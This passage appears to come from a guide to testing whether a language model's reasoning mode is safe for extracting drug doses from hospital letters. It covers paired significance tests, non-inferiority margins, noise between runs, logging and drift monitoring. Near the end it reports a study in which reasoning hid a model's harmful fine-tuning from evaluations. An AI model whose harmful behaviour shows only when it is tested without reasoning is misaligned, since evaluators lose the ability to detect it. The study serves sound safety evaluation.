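This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.47. If the modes were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 37 to 31 would occur about 47% of the time. The test therefore gives no good reason to believe reasoning is more accurate. It also doesn't prove that the modes are equally accurate, and the p-value is not the probability that they are.

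A confidence interval is more useful, because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data. With *n* letters, the standard error of the difference is:

*√(fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √67.96 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.82 percentage points*

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction from the measured gain of 0.6 points, so it runs from about −1.0 to +2.2 points. If the hospital had tested each mode on a different set of 1,000 letters, the interval would have been wider, from −1.4 to +2.6 points. Miller calls the added precision from pairing "free" because it requires only giving both modes the same questions and comparing them question by question.

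Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. With one run per mode, it simplifies to:

*letters needed ≈ 7.85 × share of letters that flip ÷ (difference to detect)²*

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. With 6.8% of letters flipping, 1,000 letters are enough to detect a difference of about 2.3 points. To detect a true gain of 0.6 points, the hospital would need almost 15,000 letters, or about 1,200 hours of pharmacists' time for the drug lists, which is hardly worthwhile for so small a gain.

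### Passing a two-point margin

The hospital could settle for knowing that reasoning isn't much less accurate. Drug regulators use non-inferiority tests for this kind of question. The analyst chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss, in advance and checks whether the whole 95% interval lies above it, as the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains. The hospital's margin is −2 points and its interval starts at −1.0, so reasoning passes.

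Passing the test rules out only a loss of more than two points, with the usual level of confidence, so reasoning could still be up to two points worse than direct answering. A loss of two points would mean 1,000 additional letters with an error each year. The hospital should therefore base its margin on how many additional errors its staff could catch, rather than copy a round number from another study.

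Showing that the modes are equivalent is harder, since the interval also has to stay below +2 points. The hospital's interval ends at +2.2, so it fails. Kaplan uses a 90% interval for equivalence. Here that interval would run from about −0.8 to just under +2.0, so it would pass. Both conventions have good precedents, so the hospital has to pick one before it sees the data.

Poor measurement makes non-inferiority easier to show. If the letters are very easy, or the scorers overlook many errors, both modes will look almost perfect and the measured difference between them will shrink. This tends to hide a real benefit when the test is whether one mode is better, but it can hide real harm in a non-inferiority test, which is why the planted errors matter. The European Medicines Agency also states that passing the margin doesn't automatically lead to a favorable decision about benefits and risks.

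### Nine severe errors created and two removed

The average treats a misplaced cholesterol tablet and a daily dose of methotrexate as equal. Suppose direct answering made 12 severe errors on the 1,000 letters. Reasoning removes 2 of them and creates 9 new ones, all among the 68 flips:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 940 | 946 |
| Wrong, not severe | 48 | 35 |
| Severe error | 12 | 19 |

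When it reasons at length, the model makes 13 fewer minor errors and 7 more severe ones. Reasoning therefore does more harm than good if a severe error is more than 13 ÷ 7, or about 1.9, times as bad as a minor one. The hospital doesn't need to decide exactly how bad each error is, because nobody would rate a possible death as less than twice as bad as a misplaced tablet.

With only 11 severe flips, the hospital can calculate the p-value exactly instead of using the approximation above. If each flip were a coin toss, the chance of two or fewer in one direction would be:

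*(1 + 11 + 55) ÷ 2¹¹ = 67 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.033*

The numbers 1, 11 and 55 are how many ways there are to get zero, one and two heads in 11 tosses. Doubling the result to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives an exact p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The hospital shouldn't conclude that the difference in severe errors is just chance. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false-alarm rate never exceeded about 4%, below the 5% it allows, so it also misses more real differences than it should. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. For 9 against 2, it gives about 0.04. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on clinical AI, also describes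 the mid-p version as often preferable in small and moderate samples.

The hospital should base its decision about patients' safety on its severe-error margin, not on whether a p-value is 0.07 or 0.04. The measured increase in severe errors is 7 per 1,000 letters, and the same interval formula gives a range from roughly 0 to 14. The range is rough because there are so few severe flips, but its upper end is far above the limit of two. Reasoning therefore fails the test for what the European Medicines Agency calls non-inferior safety, although it passed the test on accuracy.

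Part of the difficulty is that severe errors are rare. Even if the two modes were equally safe, the hospital would need more than 10,000 letters for a good chance of an interval that stays below two per 1,000. Direct answering is cheaper, already in use and about as accurate, so the hospital has little to lose by keeping it, even if such a strict rule would block almost any change. The strictness would matter more if reasoning had fixed 100 letters and broken 31. The hospital would then have good reason to collect more letters that mention high-risk drugs, where severe errors are common enough to count.

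Based on this test, the best choice is to keep reasoning off. At 50,000 letters a year, the measured difference means turning it on would add about 350 severe errors.

### Flips between identical runs

Some of the 68 flips would have happened without any change of mode. Suppose a letter is hard to read and the model gets it right nine times out of ten in either mode. Two runs on that letter will then disagree 18% of the time, whether or not they use the same mode.

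A model's results on the same problem vary between runs more than many users expect. Kaplan ran one unchanged model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems at a temperature of 0.7, and it got the same result, right or wrong, on only 31 of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

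The hospital can measure its own rate with the five runs it already has. Five runs make ten pairs within each mode, and 25 pairs with one run from each. Suppose the average numbers of letters that change between right and wrong are:

| Pair of runs | Flips per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|
| Two with reasoning off | 30 |
| Two with reasoning on | 46 |
| One of each | 68 |

The two same-mode figures average 38. Subtracting them leaves 30 flips per 1,000 letters that the mode explains. A little algebra shows why this is the right calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the model gets a particular letter right with reasoning off, and *q* the chance with reasoning on. Then:

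- two runs with reasoning off disagree with probability *2p(1 − p)*
- two runs with reasoning on disagree with probability *2q(1 − q)*
- one run of each disagrees with probability *p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)*

The third probability minus the average of the first two is *(p − q)²*. This is zero if the letter is equally likely to be right in both modes, and one if it is always right in one mode and always wrong in the other.

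Without the subtraction, the hospital would attribute to the mode more than twice as many flips as the mode explains. The same caution applies to the 55 flips in Senthil Kumar's test of Qwen3-14B. A router could not gain much from random flips, because no feature of the request predicts which run will go wrong.

The result doesn't identify 30 particular letters, because the same figure could come from 30 letters on which the mode fully determines whether the answer is right or from 120 on which it changes the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points. The hospital also shouldn't subtract 38 from the counts of fixed and broken letters. Noise creates flips in both directions, so it doesn't bias the net gain of six, but it makes that gain less certain.

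Averaging the runs reduces this uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise from generating different answers to the same question from noise due to the choice of questions. Across many tests and pairs of models, the first kind was usually larger. On a test of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. For the hospital's letters, the gains would be smaller:

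| Letters | Runs per mode | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | ±1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | ±1.1 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | ±0.8 points |
| 4,000 | 5 | ±0.6 points |

Five runs per letter are clearly worth doing, but beyond that the hospital needs more letters rather than more runs. It should average the scores across runs rather than count a letter as right if any of the five runs was right, because staff will see only one answer per letter.

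The repeated runs also help show which of the nine new severe errors are likely to be noise. The hospital found these nine letters in the first run, so it should judge them by the other four runs. Suppose that on six of the letters, reasoning repeats the severe error in at least three of those four runs, while direct answering never makes it. Those six errors are very unlikely to be noise. The model may just read the other three letters inconsistently. Severe errors will also appear on new letters in the later runs, so the fairest overall comparison is the average number of severe errors per run in each mode.

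### Format, truncation and confidence

A wrong dose and an unreadable answer both count as failures, but the hospital should record them separately. Software can detect a missing field and ask the model again, while a wrong dose in the right format goes straight into the patient's record. If the finished product will retry malformed answers, the hospital should also retry them in the test and report the results with and without retries.

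The model can also hit the token cap before it finishes reasoning. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* warns that this can leave an empty answer, which some tests can't process. Suppose that while tuning, the hospital finds empty answers for 14 of the 300 letters with reasoning on. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,000 test letters would have failed because of the cap, more than the number that reasoning broke. The hospital raises the cap and checks that the empty answers are gone before it runs the main test. It also counts any remaining truncated answers as failures, because leaving them out would remove the letters on which the model reasoned longest.

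Confidence matters if the hospital wants pharmacists to check the least certain answers. Expected calibration error is a useful summary, but the more direct question is how many severe errors would get past the pharmacists. Suppose they have time to check 100 letters in every 1,000:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 12 | 19 |
| Among the 100 least confident answers | 8 | 9 |
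| Severe errors nobody checks | 4 | 10 |

Here review widens the relative gap between the modes, because reasoning makes the model more confident in some of its wrong doses. With other figures, review could also favor reasoning.

Confidence scores can be useful without being well calibrated. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) tested the confidence scores that models gave to information in documents. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, but a statistical test rejected calibration in all four comparisons. The researchers therefore set their thresholds using separate data with known answers. The hospital can do the same with its 300 tuning letters, setting one threshold for each mode.

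Another possible safeguard is to run both modes on every letter and have a pharmacist check each disagreement. That would catch all 68 flips and leave at most 23 errors per 1,000 letters, down from 60. It is much less effective against severe errors, because reasoning fixed only 2 of the 12 that direct answering made, and both modes may give the same wrong dose in the other 10. A program that compares each dose with the drug's normal range could catch more of these and would cost almost nothing to run.

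### Choosing a mode for each task

The result applies to drug doses in clinic letters and not to everything the hospital uses the model for. For each task, it can apply the same rules in this order:

1. Reject a mode that exceeds the limit on severe errors, or for which the evidence can't rule out a large excess, unless a person or program reliably catches those errors.
2. Among the remaining modes, choose the one with the lower total cost, counting errors by severity as well as tokens and waiting time.
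3. If the difference is too small to measure, keep the current mode or choose the cheaper one.

The limits should differ between tasks. When the model suggests diagnoses for a doctor to consider, the hospital may accept more wrong suggestions in exchange for finding a disease the doctor had missed. The hospital would need to redefine severe errors, and the most serious might be leaving out a diagnosis.

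The hospital may also notice that reasoning helps with certain letters. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 letters describe a changing dose, such as a steroid that the patient reduces every week, and these letters account for 24 of the 37 fixes, 5 of the 31 breaks and none of the new severe errors. This makes sense, since the model has to work out today's dose from a schedule. If a router turned reasoning on only for these letters, accuracy would apparently rise from 94.0% to 95.9%.

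That figure is probably too high, because the hospital chose the rule after seeing which letters improved. If the mode makes no real difference in any of 20 groups of letters, there is still a 64% chance that at least one group will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The hospital therefore needs a fresh sample to confirm the rule.

The hospital should test the router together with everything around it, including the retries and the program that reads the answers. A classifier that recognizes 95% of the letters with changing doses could still miss the most dangerous ones. The router might also remove part of a long letter, or time out and fall back to another model. The hospital should compare the final drug records from the whole system with those from direct answering, using the same paired test and limit on severe errors. Collecting more letters with changing doses would make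 this test more efficient, because the router leaves the mode unchanged on all the others.

### Logging the mode that actually ran

A model doesn't always reason when reasoning is turned on. Anthropic advises developers to run a representative sample of their traffic and compare how often Claude thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good its answers are. If the hospital's model used no reasoning tokens on 280 of the 1,000 letters, the test compared direct answering with a setting in which the model reasons on 72% of letters.

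The main comparison should still include all 1,000 letters, because the hospital controls only the setting. Dropping the 280 letters where the model skipped reasoning would also bias the result, since those were probably the easiest. But the hospital needs the count of skipped letters to interpret later changes. If the share of letters with reasoning falls from 72% to 40% after an update, the setting no longer has the effect it had in the test.

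For each letter, the hospital should log:

| Item | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | A change in the model behind the product |
| Prompt version and requested setting | A change made by the hospital's own staff |
| The router's choice | Letters sent to the wrong mode |
| Number of reasoning tokens | Whether the model reasoned, and for how long |
| Reason the reply ended | Answers cut off by the token cap |
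| Retries, confidence and final drug record | How a wrong entry got past the checks |

These logs contain medical information, so they need the same protection as the letters. Keeping them lets the hospital trace a severe error to its cause months later, when nobody could reproduce the original request exactly.

### Staged release

If the router passes its test on fresh letters, the hospital first runs it alongside direct answering without adding its answers to patients' records. Next, pharmacists check every drug record it produces in one department. The hospital reduces the checking and adds other departments only after that step, and keeps a switch that restores direct answering at once.

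The early stages can reveal large faults, such as a file format that the router can't read, but they are poor at detecting small increases in severe errors. In 500 letters, a system that makes 12 severe errors per 1,000 will make about 6, and one that makes 19 per 1,000 will make 9 or 10. Chance could easily produce or hide that difference, so a first month without obvious problems can't replace the paired test. Silent running is valuable partly because it lets the hospital compare both systems on the same letters.

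Waiting for complaints is even less reliable. After Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, it at first found users' reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Doctors may not notice a wrong dose, or may correct it without telling anyone. During each stage, the hospital should have pharmacists check a random sample of records that nobody has questioned.

### Testing again after a change

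The hospital should repeat the comparison when it changes the model, prompt, effort setting or router, when a provider changes a default, or when a large clinic starts using a new letter template. OpenAI similarly advises developers to run representative tests when they move to a new model, and to keep the current effort level at first if the new model supports it. If the hospital changed the model and the effort level together, it couldn't tell which had caused a new error.

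Models sometimes change without notice. Kaplan's study of drift cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that researchers ran twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second run, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Providers can often point a general model name to a new version, so the hospital should request a dated version where one exists.

The hospital can watch for unannounced changes to the model by running the same 200 letters every week. Two runs of the unchanged model with reasoning off differed on 30 letters per 1,000, so the hospital should expect about 6 differences in 200. Thirteen or more would occur by chance about once in two years, so 13 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. A new severe error on a letter that the model has always read correctly deserves attention even if the total stays low. Rerunning the same letters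 can't detect changes in the letters the hospital handles, so it also needs to score a small sample of new ones every few months.

Each repeat of the test should cover both reasoning and direct answers, even if the hospital uses only one. Kaplan trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior looked no worse than after training on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same models behaved steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change.

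That experiment used a small model and deliberately harmful data, so it doesn't show that ordinary updates cause such damage. But a hospital might well train a model on its own letters, test it only with reasoning on, and then, to save money, turn reasoning off a year later without testing the model again.
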